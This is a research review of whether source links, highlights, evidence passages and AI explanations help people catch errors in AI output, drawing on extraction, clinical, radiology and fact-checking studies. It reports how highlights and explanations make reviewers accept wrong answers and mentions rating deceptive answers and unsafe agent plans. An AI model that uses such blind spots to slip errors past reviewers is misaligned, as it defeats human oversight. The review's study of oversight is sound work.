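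The trial concerned the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that shows an article beside the data extraction form. The person extracting the data drops a flag on the passage where they found each item. *Data Abstraction Assistant (DAA)* describes how a second person can click a flag to jump to that passage. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the trial's protocol, set out a plan to pair a less experienced person with a more experienced one. Each pair would handle two articles with flags, where one person extracted the data and the other checked it; two with the same checking but no flags; and two where both people extracted the data independently, then settled their differences.

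*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) reports results for 26 pairs. The final data contained errors in 17% of items with flags and 16% without. The odds of an error were 1.08 times as high with flags (95% interval 0.99 to 1.17), so any benefit is probably very small. Flags also added 20 minutes per article (95% interval 1 to 40). An earlier conference abstract by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, reported a time of about 90 minutes both with and without flags. The time saving in its title came from having a second person check the data instead of extracting it again, and was just as large without flags.

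The extra time may have little relevance to AI tools. The researchers timed the whole process, and the forms had a median of 121 items per study, so placing the flags could easily account for some of the 20 minutes. Software that places the links would remove that work. The lack of any improvement in accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the links came from people who had read the article, and a second person could then correct each entry. One possible reason is that a flag takes the checker back to the passage the first person used, while the evidence of a mistake may be elsewhere in the article. Another is that the team counted omissions as errors, and an item the first person never found has no flag.

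Later studies replaced the first person with a language model. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared human-only extraction with a process in which Claude, Anthropic's model, extracted the data and a person verified it. The study used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet in six systematic reviews then under way, with 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In a much smaller experiment, *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* gave two medical researchers 360 extraction tasks each and provided the output of an AI model called LEADS for half of the tasks.

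In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients the physicians had only the health record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the source notes.

| Study | Comparison | Accuracy | Time | Separates the effect of links? |
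|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Abstraction Assistant trial | Human extraction and checking, with and without links | 17% errors with links, 16% without | 20 minutes longer per article with links | Yes, but with no AI |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude's extraction checked by a person, against human-only extraction | 91.0% against 89.0% | Median of 41 minutes saved per study | No |
| LEADS experiment | Extraction with and without AI output | 85% against 80% | 83.3 seconds per task against 113.9 | No |
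| Verma and colleagues | Health record with an AI summary, against the record alone | 86.7% against 88.1%, not significant | 9.45 minutes against 10.30, not significant | No |

In the two extraction studies, people with AI output were somewhat more accurate and considerably faster than people without it. But the comparison groups had no AI output, so the gains could come from the quality of the model's answers rather than the links. To isolate the effect of the links, researchers would have to give both groups the same AI output and only one group the links.

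The LEADS experiment also suggests that an answer can itself help reviewers find its source, as a link does. Participants said that the AI's output helped them find the relevant place in the article, where they could check and correct it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the model extracted "214 patients" can search the article for "214", while someone working unaided has to read until they find the figure. Links may therefore save less time for a distinctive number than for a claim that paraphrases its source. In a similar trial in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, correcting AI extractions also worked better than extracting by hand, but the trial had only two participants, with ten studies each.

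Elicit, a commercial tool, links each extracted value to the quote, table or figure behind it, and the company argues that this keeps verification from using up the time that AI saves. It cites a randomised trial in which the tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0% over 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. That result describes the extraction and doesn't show whether the links help people catch errors. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 100 values to find one hallucination, and the task gets harder as models improve.

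### Clinical summaries and whether errors get corrected

The references Verma and colleagues tested were much less convenient than those in Traceable Text. A list at the bottom of each summary gave the identifier, type and date of the notes behind it. A physician had to scroll down to see which note a statement came from, then find the line in that note. Physicians liked being able to verify the content but asked for references that would appear when they pointed at a statement. They also wanted to know who had written the original information so they could judge how reliable it was.

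When physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. Their accuracy on these questions was about the same whether they relied on the summary or on the record. Physicians noticed some inaccuracies and gaps in the summaries, but the study did not count how many of the summaries' errors they caught or corrected.

The number of edits a reviewer makes is not a good substitute for such a count. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a reviewer may leave a draft almost unchanged either because it is accurate or because they have not looked closely. Someone has to compare the finished text with the record to tell which.

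*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* assessed edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Physicians edited summaries written by either a language model or other clinicians, with up to 10 minutes to review the record and 3 minutes to edit. The AI summaries needed less editing, but physician evaluators thought they still contained more invented material after editing than the human ones did. This material was not usually severe. The time limits may have left more errors in place than an unhurried review would. The study did not test links, but it shows that hallucinations can survive review by someone able to change the text, which is why the effect of links on correction matters. *CARE* (2026) counted how many hallucinated sentences clinicians removed or rewrote, but it tested warning marks instead of links.

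### Errors that links expose and errors they miss

Whether a link helps probably depends on the kind of error the model made. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared data that Elicit and ChatGPT extracted in July 2024 with data that humans extracted from the same 30 articles. Seven of the 180 AI extractions contained fabricated or otherwise incorrect data, and five of those seven included a value that appeared nowhere in the article. Source links should work well for catching such values, because no passage contains them.

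Two extractions included a real value with the wrong label. A link could mislead the reviewer here, because the number matches the one in the linked passage. To catch the error, the reviewer also has to read the row and column headings. SymGen's labels help with this, as in the example where "38" turned out to be a shooting percentage. One extraction was a correct calculation from the wrong figures, which a reviewer could spot only if the link led to those figures.

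Dates can cause the same problem in clinical summaries. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes summaries that attributed old test results to the current visit or presented long-standing conditions as new complaints. A link to an old blood test would show the same value as the summary, so it would seem to confirm the mistake unless it also showed the date of the test. The paper recommends tying statements to timestamps and linked notes, but it did not test whether this helps clinicians notice the errors.

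Many extraction errors come from misinterpreting the source rather than inventing content. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4's data extraction with manual extraction in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, using five studies of infusion pumps that connect to health records. They found 21 discrepancies in 120 items. Thirteen were misclassifications, such as treating a broad outcome of introducing the pumps as an effect of connecting them to the records, and only two were hallucinations. A link can take a reviewer to the right passage for a misclassified item, but the reviewer still has to know the subject well enough to classify it correctly.

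Links help least with omissions because there is no phrase to link to the source. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, 9.0% of items were still wrong after a person had verified Claude's work, compared with 11.0% for human-only extraction. Missed items were the most common error in both. Major errors were about equally frequent, at 2.5% and 2.7%. A missing value leaves an empty field in an extraction form, but no visible gap in a summary.

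## Can highlights make reviewers miss errors?

Patients in the Traceable Text study answered far more questions correctly when links connected a faulty summary to the medical note. Highlighting the evidence also shows readers where to look, but the results were mixed when *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested it on students checking a language model's answers. With highlights, the students worked faster and accepted more of the correct answers, but they recognised far fewer of the wrong ones.

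### Highlighted Chain of Thought

Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) prompts a model with eight worked examples and an instruction to follow their format. The model first rewrites the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and answer, putting the matching tag around each phrase that uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

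Nguyen and colleagues tagged their first examples by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if the question could not be answered without it. The model learns this rule only by imitating those examples, and nothing checks which phrases it tags, so it can leave a key fact unhighlighted.

For the user study, the team collected 120 answers that 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had written in this format. Half answered arithmetic word problems and half questions about a short passage, and in each half 30 answers were right and 30 wrong. The team removed the tags to make a second set with the same wording, so any difference between the groups should come from the colours and not the reasoning.

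Each of the 63 students judged 10 answers, either all with highlights or all without. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside resources.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted (*a*) | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers recognised (*d*) | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The students became more willing to accept answers overall and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The standard index of sensitivity in signal detection theory, calculated from these rates, fell from about 1.39 to 1.14.

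The harm on wrong answers is better established than the benefit on correct ones. Scores varied widely between students, so both estimates are imprecise. If the two groups were about the same size and the spreads in the paper are standard deviations between students, the 95% interval for the loss on wrong answers is roughly 4 to 30 percentage points. The interval for correct answers includes zero, running from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 18.

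The team recorded a rejection whenever a student ran out of time, which may have exaggerated both effects. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out would count as a detection if the answer was wrong and a false rejection if it was right. An extra 7% of time-outs in this group would explain the whole gain on correct answers. Explaining the whole loss on wrong answers would take an extra 38%, which seems unlikely when the average time was about a minute.

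### Does the gain in overall accuracy justify the missed errors?

Highlights raised *a* by 5.66 points and lowered *d* by 17.38. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct, overall accuracy rises only when

5.66·*p* > 17.38·(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to exceed about 75%. The table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers from models of different quality. Each cell gives the figure without highlights and then the figure with them.

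| Model's answers that are correct | Reviewers' overall accuracy | Missed errors | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.2% → 72.6% | 111 → 181 | 127 → 93 |
| 75% | 77.2% → 77.1% | 69 → 113 | 159 → 116 |
| 90% | 78.2% → 81.5% | 28 → 45 | 191 → 140 |
| 99% | 78.8% → 84.2% | 3 → 5 | 210 → 154 |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights help overall because models are usually right. They put each model's accuracy on 17 sets of test questions into the same formula and estimate that highlights would raise reviewers' accuracy by 3.33 points on average. For SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models often got wrong, they estimate a loss of about 2 points.

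The arithmetic is correct, but approving everything can give higher overall accuracy than reviewing. If the model is right 90% of the time, approving everything would score 90%, while reviewers with highlights would score 81.5%. At the students' rates, review with highlights is more accurate than both review without them and no review only if the model is right between about 75% and 78% of the time. With better models, reviewers score higher with highlights than without them partly because highlights bring them closer to approving everything.

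Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. At 90% model accuracy, highlights prevent about 51 false rejections and let through about 17 more errors. If a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false rejection, highlights reduce the total cost only when

*k* < 0.33·*p* / (1 − *p*)

The limit is about 3 when the model is right 90% of the time, 6 at 95% and 32 at 99%. In medicine, a missed error could easily do more than three times as much harm as a false rejection. In low-stakes work, such as sorting customer comments by topic, the two mistakes might be about equally harmful, and highlights would be worth using.

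Highlights also save time. If they save 15 seconds per answer, reviewers would finish 1,000 answers about four hours sooner. At 90% model accuracy, that is roughly 15 minutes saved for each additional error missed. A team could use that time to check the riskiest answers again, but the benefit would depend on whether the second reviewer found errors the first one missed.

These estimates assume that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rarer, which is doubtful. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes extensive evidence that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of checking text, students would catch fewer errors at 90% model accuracy than the table suggests, with or without highlights. Nobody measured whether the gap between the two displays grows or shrinks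 as errors become rarer.

Asking for highlights also makes the models more accurate, a benefit the user study did not capture because both groups judged the same answers. Averaged over five models and four arithmetic tests, the share of wrong answers fell from about 12.5% to 9.8%. At the students' detection rates, however, reviewers would still miss more errors, about 44 per 1,000 answers instead of 35. The prompting method would have to remove about 38% of the model's errors to offset reviewers' lower detection rate with highlights, and in these tests it removed 21%.

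Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlights may create a false sense of reliability in medicine, law and finance. They advise people to treat highlights as an aid to inspection, not as proof.

### Highlights without an AI answer

In the HoT study, the highlights always came with an answer, so the answer itself could have persuaded the students. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested highlights without an AI-suggested answer. Crowdworkers decided whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether an abstract concerned technology for online social contact, or whether an Amazon review was about a book.

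Other workers had supplied the highlights, and two researchers rated their quality. A highlight was "bad" if it could lead a reader to the wrong decision. Depending on their group, workers saw useful highlights on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the texts, and bad highlights on the rest. Another group saw no highlights. The 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements.

Even the group with only useful highlights was not significantly more accurate than the plain-text group, but poor highlights could reduce accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, an easy task where the median worker with plain text got 94% right, the group whose highlights were one-third useful did significantly worse than every other group.

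The clearest benefit was speed. Useful highlights cut the median decision time for Amazon reviews from 15.6 seconds to 9.5. In a more demanding version of the task, with six abstracts to a page and useful highlights on 83% of them, the median fell from 23.4 seconds to 13.1. Median accuracy stayed at 67%.

Workers whose highlights were never useful decided faster than those whose highlights were useful a third of the time. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to ignore the highlights and looked elsewhere in the text. If so, occasional bad highlights may be hard to guard against, because reviewers have little reason to ignore highlights that are usually right and may follow the bad ones too.

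The team also tested highlights from three algorithms from 2018 and 2019, and these highlights were useful on only 18% to 62% of texts. One algorithm, built to answer questions, looked for a supporting passage even when the text contained none. An abstract unrelated to social technology could therefore get a highlight suggesting that it was about social technology. Ramírez and colleagues propose leaving such texts unmarked or highlighting evidence against the classification. Today's models choose passages far better, but a system that has to highlight support for every answer can still make an unsupported answer look supported.

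### Marks on medical images

Radiology software often draws a box or a coloured heatmap over the part of an image that influenced its advice. These marks resemble highlights in text, and researchers have tested what happens when the advice is wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, to shorten its title, tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks.

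In this aneurysm study, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without the false marks. Experience may protect reviewers, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the mark from that of the AI's advice.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did separate them and found the opposite. They asked radiologists to decide whether patients needed a follow-up scan for a possible lung lesion. Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays once without advice and three times with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice and made it wrong for 12 images. In one session, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever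 the advice was "abnormal".

| Wrong advice | Radiologists' mistake | No AI | Advice, no box | Advice with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" for an image with cancer | No follow-up | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| "Abnormal" for an image without cancer | Unnecessary follow-up | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice did a great deal of harm, but boxes seemed to reduce it. Radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers with boxes (*p* = 0.04), while the difference in unnecessary follow-ups was not statistically significant. The images with missed cancers had no boxes, because the advice for them was "normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which left them more able to search the unmarked ones.

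That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis included five radiologists and only four cancers with wrong advice, which makes 20 readings per session. The improvement amounts to two or three of those readings. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the images three times.

Other trials suggest that highlights add little to the AI's advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, heatmaps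 alone barely changed radiologists' accuracy (75.0% without, 75.3% with). When radiologists changed a diagnosis because of a heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result. Radiologists scored 83.8% with explainable AI and 79.1% with an AI that gave no explanation, on a measure that weights images with and without disease equally. But both groups detected 90.4% of disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms.

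A highlight can fail to help reviewers even when it exposes the AI's mistake. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with deliberately biased models, in which explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these explanations still did not recover from the drop in accuracy that the biased advice caused.

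### Why would highlights hide errors?

One possible reason reviewers miss errors is that highlights draw their attention away from the rest of the text. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) cites evidence that highlighted passages attract readers' eyes whether or not they are important. But readers in the same research also looked at important words that had no highlight, so colour did not fully control their attention.

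A wrong answer that students accepted in the HoT study shows how highlights could make reviewers miss an error. A passage about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter, from 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model did not highlight the 37-yard field goal, and it answered that he had kicked two. A student who checked only the highlighted text would find two field goals and agree.

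Research on medical images gives this explanation mixed support. Kunar and Watson describe earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when a computer marked the wrong area of a mammogram than when it marked nothing. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, link such cues to stopping a search too soon. But Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that boxes made three radiologists look at more of the lung and spend about five seconds longer on each image. Their eye-tracking analysis covered only images with correctly placed boxes. A mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues cite found that readers looked at less of the breast when they had AI support.

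The three radiologists also differed greatly in how closely they followed the boxes. One agreed with the software on about 95% of images. On the 12 healthy images with a misplaced box, this radiologist was right on 2, compared with 7 without boxes. The other two were right on 11 and 10. An average across reviewers can therefore hide one person who accepts nearly all of the software's output.

Another possible cause is that people take highlights as a sign that the answer has been checked. Matching colours in the question and answer look like careful work, even though they show only that the answer mentions a fact, not that it uses the fact correctly. If this is the cause, highlights should make reviewers miss errors even when every relevant fact is highlighted.

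Some of the other wrong answers that students accepted fit this second account better, because no missing highlight hid the mistake. In one, the model highlighted the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, it did not subtract a youth club's contribution when working out how much money someone still needed for a festival. In a third, it named three regions where an uprising had started but gave the total as six. But students without highlights also accepted 28% of wrong answers, so we can't conclude from a few examples that the highlights were responsible.

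Expertise may not remove the effect. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of connected items, put too much trust in wrong model outputs when a helpful-looking diagram came with them. Marking uncertainty can have a similar effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors.

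Both causes could operate at once, and the HoT study was not designed to separate them. An experiment could do so by showing people the same wrong answer in three versions, one with the decisive fact highlighted, one with only other facts highlighted, and one with no highlights. If attention is the main problem, people who see the decisive fact highlighted should catch the error about as often as those who see no highlights, but if people take highlights as a sign that the answer is correct, they should still miss it.

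The type of help may also explain why highlights did harm here when source links had improved error detection among patients. The patients had to find and understand a line in an unfamiliar medical note, which the links made much easier. The students already had a short question, and while highlights could save them some reading, the students still had to check any multiplication and fill in missing steps themselves.

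### Warnings and the order of display

Kunar and Watson tested whether warnings could keep people from trusting highlights too much. People with no medical training searched mammograms for masses, with red boxes marking suspicious areas. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss cancers made no difference. A stronger warning, with an instruction to ignore the boxes, reduced both missed masses and false alarms when the boxes were wrong, and people still benefited from correct boxes.

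In those experiments, half of the images contained a mass. When only 10% did, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. This is discouraging for the review of good AI systems, where errors are rare and missing one is often worse than raising a false alarm.

Showing highlights only after a first reading may work better. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. They did miss slightly more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11%, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start). A text reviewer could read the question and answer in plain type before turning the highlights on. That would probably reduce the time that highlights save, and the mammogram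 experiment does not show whether it would help reviewers catch more errors in text.

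## Is raw evidence better for reviewers than the AI's own explanation?

In the HoT study, coloured links between a question and its answer made students accept more answers, whether right or wrong. A written explanation can have the same effect more strongly. In a 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues, people recognised about 40% of wrong answers when they read an AI's explanation and about 81% when they read passages from the source. Other experiments also favour raw evidence, although a few passages may not be enough to check a long answer, and practised reviewers may gain nothing from them.

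### Passages, full articles and explanations

In the CSIRO study, 162 participants checked answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, including the location of the research, its main finding and the threats to the animal. A wrong answer might place a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. One group had the whole article, another saw only the three best-matching paragraphs, and a third saw only an explanation. GPT-OSS:20B, the small open OpenAI model that had extracted the answers, also wrote the explanations.

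| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (*a*), approximate | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers recognised (*d*), approximate | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (*p* = 0.08), so accuracy alone would have hidden the most important result. The last two rows follow from the published averages. When 30% of answers are wrong,

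accuracy = 0.7·*a* + 0.3·*d*

acceptance = 0.7·*a* + 0.3·(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

*d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 40%. These results could be off by a few points because the 30% was an average. They are consistent with the team's own test of the wrong answers, in which the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups.

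The explanations seem to have increased people's willingness to accept answers more than they reduced their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The sensitivity index from signal detection theory, which measures that ability, is about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations when calculated from the approximate rates. The figure for explanations is the least certain because the index changes quickly when a rate is close to 100%. If the main effect was on willingness to accept answers, more suspicious reviewers could catch some of the missed errors, but they would also reject more correct answers.

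People who saw the passages also rejected about 16% of correct answers. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and reviewers make mistakes at the same rates. Out of 1,000 answers, reviewers with passages would miss about 10 errors and reject about 150 correct answers, while reviewers with explanations would miss about 30 errors and reject 18 correct answers. Catching 20 more errors would justify the extra false rejections in a patient's record, but perhaps not in a rough first draft of a dataset.

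The team got these explanations by telling the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Participants were told instead that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was or wasn't correct, so they had some reason to believe a confident explanation. For some wrong answers, the model explained the mistake despite the instruction, and the team kept these explanations. Some of the errors that people caught were therefore ones the AI had pointed out. A prompt that asked the model to look for mistakes might have produced much more useful explanations.

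Participants' own reports gave little sign of the problem. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, and the explanation group trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. But the explanation group trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the passage group. Irons and colleagues suggest that trust and acceptance may reinforce each other. Their results fit the theory that automating a decision is riskier than automating the search for information.

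The display had no significant effect on accuracy for short answers, such as a location. But when an answer combined information from across the article, such as a list of threats, people who saw the full article were significantly more accurate than those who saw explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people who saw passages, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

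The passage group accepted fewer of these longer answers than the full-article group did. Three paragraphs may contain only part of the support for a list, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to reject answers they cannot fully confirm. A link to the full document beside the passages would let reviewers read further, but each participant in this study saw only one type of display.

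### Which parts of an AI fact-check help?

A written explanation usually combines evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated these parts in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini model had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers judged everyone else against those labels.

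A second AI, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, also checked the sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence.

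This AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when the team took a majority vote for each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. The team therefore used the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

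The next experiment had ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without AI assistance, and the other nine saw different selections from the AI rater's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Everyone could also search the web. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences for three of the groups.

| What people saw | All hard sentences | When the AI rater was right | When the AI rater was wrong |
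|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

Search results with quotes were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but hurt accuracy enough when it was wrong to cancel most of the benefit. People who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. With a verdict alone, the drop was not quite significant.

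A quote can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If the AI finds the right web page but misreads it, a person who reads the quote can notice the mistake. A verdict gives the person a reason to stop before reading the quote. This happened even though the display included a warning that the information could be misleading and the verdict could be wrong, and the confidence score, where shown, was low for all of these sentences.

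Reviewers who saw search results without the selected quotes were 68.7% accurate, barely better than with no assistance. This suggests that choosing the right quotes was an important part of the help, though the difference in accuracy between the displays with and without the quotes was not statistically significant.

These results come from the sentences the AI rater was least confident about. When it was more confident, some displays that included its conclusions did better than quotes alone, which is unsurprising because its conclusions were then usually right. Jain and colleagues therefore argue that designers should choose a display for the particular items people will review, not for the whole dataset.

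The study's table also groups sentences by whether the AI rater was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate, so its figures aren't quite detection rates. A mistake could mean accepting a false sentence or rejecting a true one, and the figures don't show which kind the quotes prevented.

Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but they did no better than the others, with or without assistance. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, a bonus had reduced overreliance. Perhaps the results differed because anyone who tries harder can solve a maze, while extra effort may not settle a claim when the web contains conflicting or incomplete evidence.

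### The effect of practice, and errors nobody reviews

To find out how well the whole system could work, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotes. These raters' majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, better than the AI rater alone or the AI combined with unaided people.

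The evidence may not explain all of this gain. The team had opened this round to people from the earlier experiments, who had already practised the task. In a later experiment, unaided people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time across the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. Search results and quotes no longer helped them, and a display with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate. Combining the AI's verdicts with the unaided people's votes gave 90.3% accuracy, one point below the best result with evidence.

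This matters in workplaces, where the same staff may check AI output for years. Evidence might help new reviewers most, because experienced ones already know where to look. But these reviewers could search the web and check one sentence at a time, whereas an experienced doctor with a long patient record may still need help finding the right line.

The system also leaves many mistakes unreviewed. Based on the published accuracies, about 170 of the 1,918 final ratings were wrong. Nobody had checked about 125 of these, because the AI rater's confidence was above 62%. A better display for the 280 hard sentences could not have fixed these mistakes. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high, because the team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences it used to measure final accuracy.

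### Are people right where the AI is wrong?

Sending items to people can improve on an AI only if they correctly judge some of the items it gets wrong. Rishub Jain and other researchers ran two follow-up studies to look for this pattern outside fact-checking.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sets of test questions, on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. They left one set out of the combined analysis because the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got almost all of it right. On the rest, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items.

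Accuracy would therefore be about 78% if the right answer were chosen whenever either the AI or the people had it. The best method of combining their answers reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone. The methods relied on how confident the AI and the people were, but the AI was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence didn't help identify which answers were wrong.

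*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 416 human raters and 3,957 items, including answers that might be deceptive and plans for AI agents that might be unsafe. People and AI were more evenly matched here, with 62.5% accuracy for a vote of three people and 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. On 12.7% of items, the people were right and Claude was wrong. Once again, a perfect choice between the two on each item would give 78% accuracy, but the methods the team tested did not reliably beat the better of the two.

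Both studies also gave people help that included possible answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the items where the AI was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. The gain of 5.3 points on items the AI had got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

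Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three possible answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. But people still found it hard to choose a correct alternative. On one set of deception questions, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

The three suggestions most clearly hurt accuracy on questions that Claude Sonnet answered wrongly. Unaided people got 36.7% of these right, but people with the suggestions got 20.6%. In 1,000 questions, people with the suggestions would therefore correct about 71 of the model's errors, instead of about 127. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on questions that the model had answered correctly. A second kind of help, in which Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered many of them, had a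 similar effect.

For the agent plans, the result is close to a detection rate. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three suggestions and 84.9% with the smaller questions. People with help were better at recognising safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between groups are observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

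Neither follow-up tested search results and quotes on their own, so they don't show whether plain evidence would preserve more of people's corrections. They do show why it might, since a person who agrees with the AI more often adds less to a system that already has the AI's answer, even if the person's own accuracy goes up. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence-focused displays, especially on confident wrong answers, which a system like Jain's would never send to a person.

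### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

An explanation doesn't help people review an answer if it persuades them equally well whether the answer is right or wrong. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a measure of this called error verifiability. It requires two judgements of each answer, one based on the question and answer alone and one that also takes in the model's working or explanation.

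The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers that the judge accepted
- wrong answers that the judge rejected
- correct answers that the judge accepted
- correct answers that the judge rejected

For each group, the researchers calculate the share of answers that are judged correctly once the explanation is visible. If these shares are *v*₁ to *v*₄, the score is

*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

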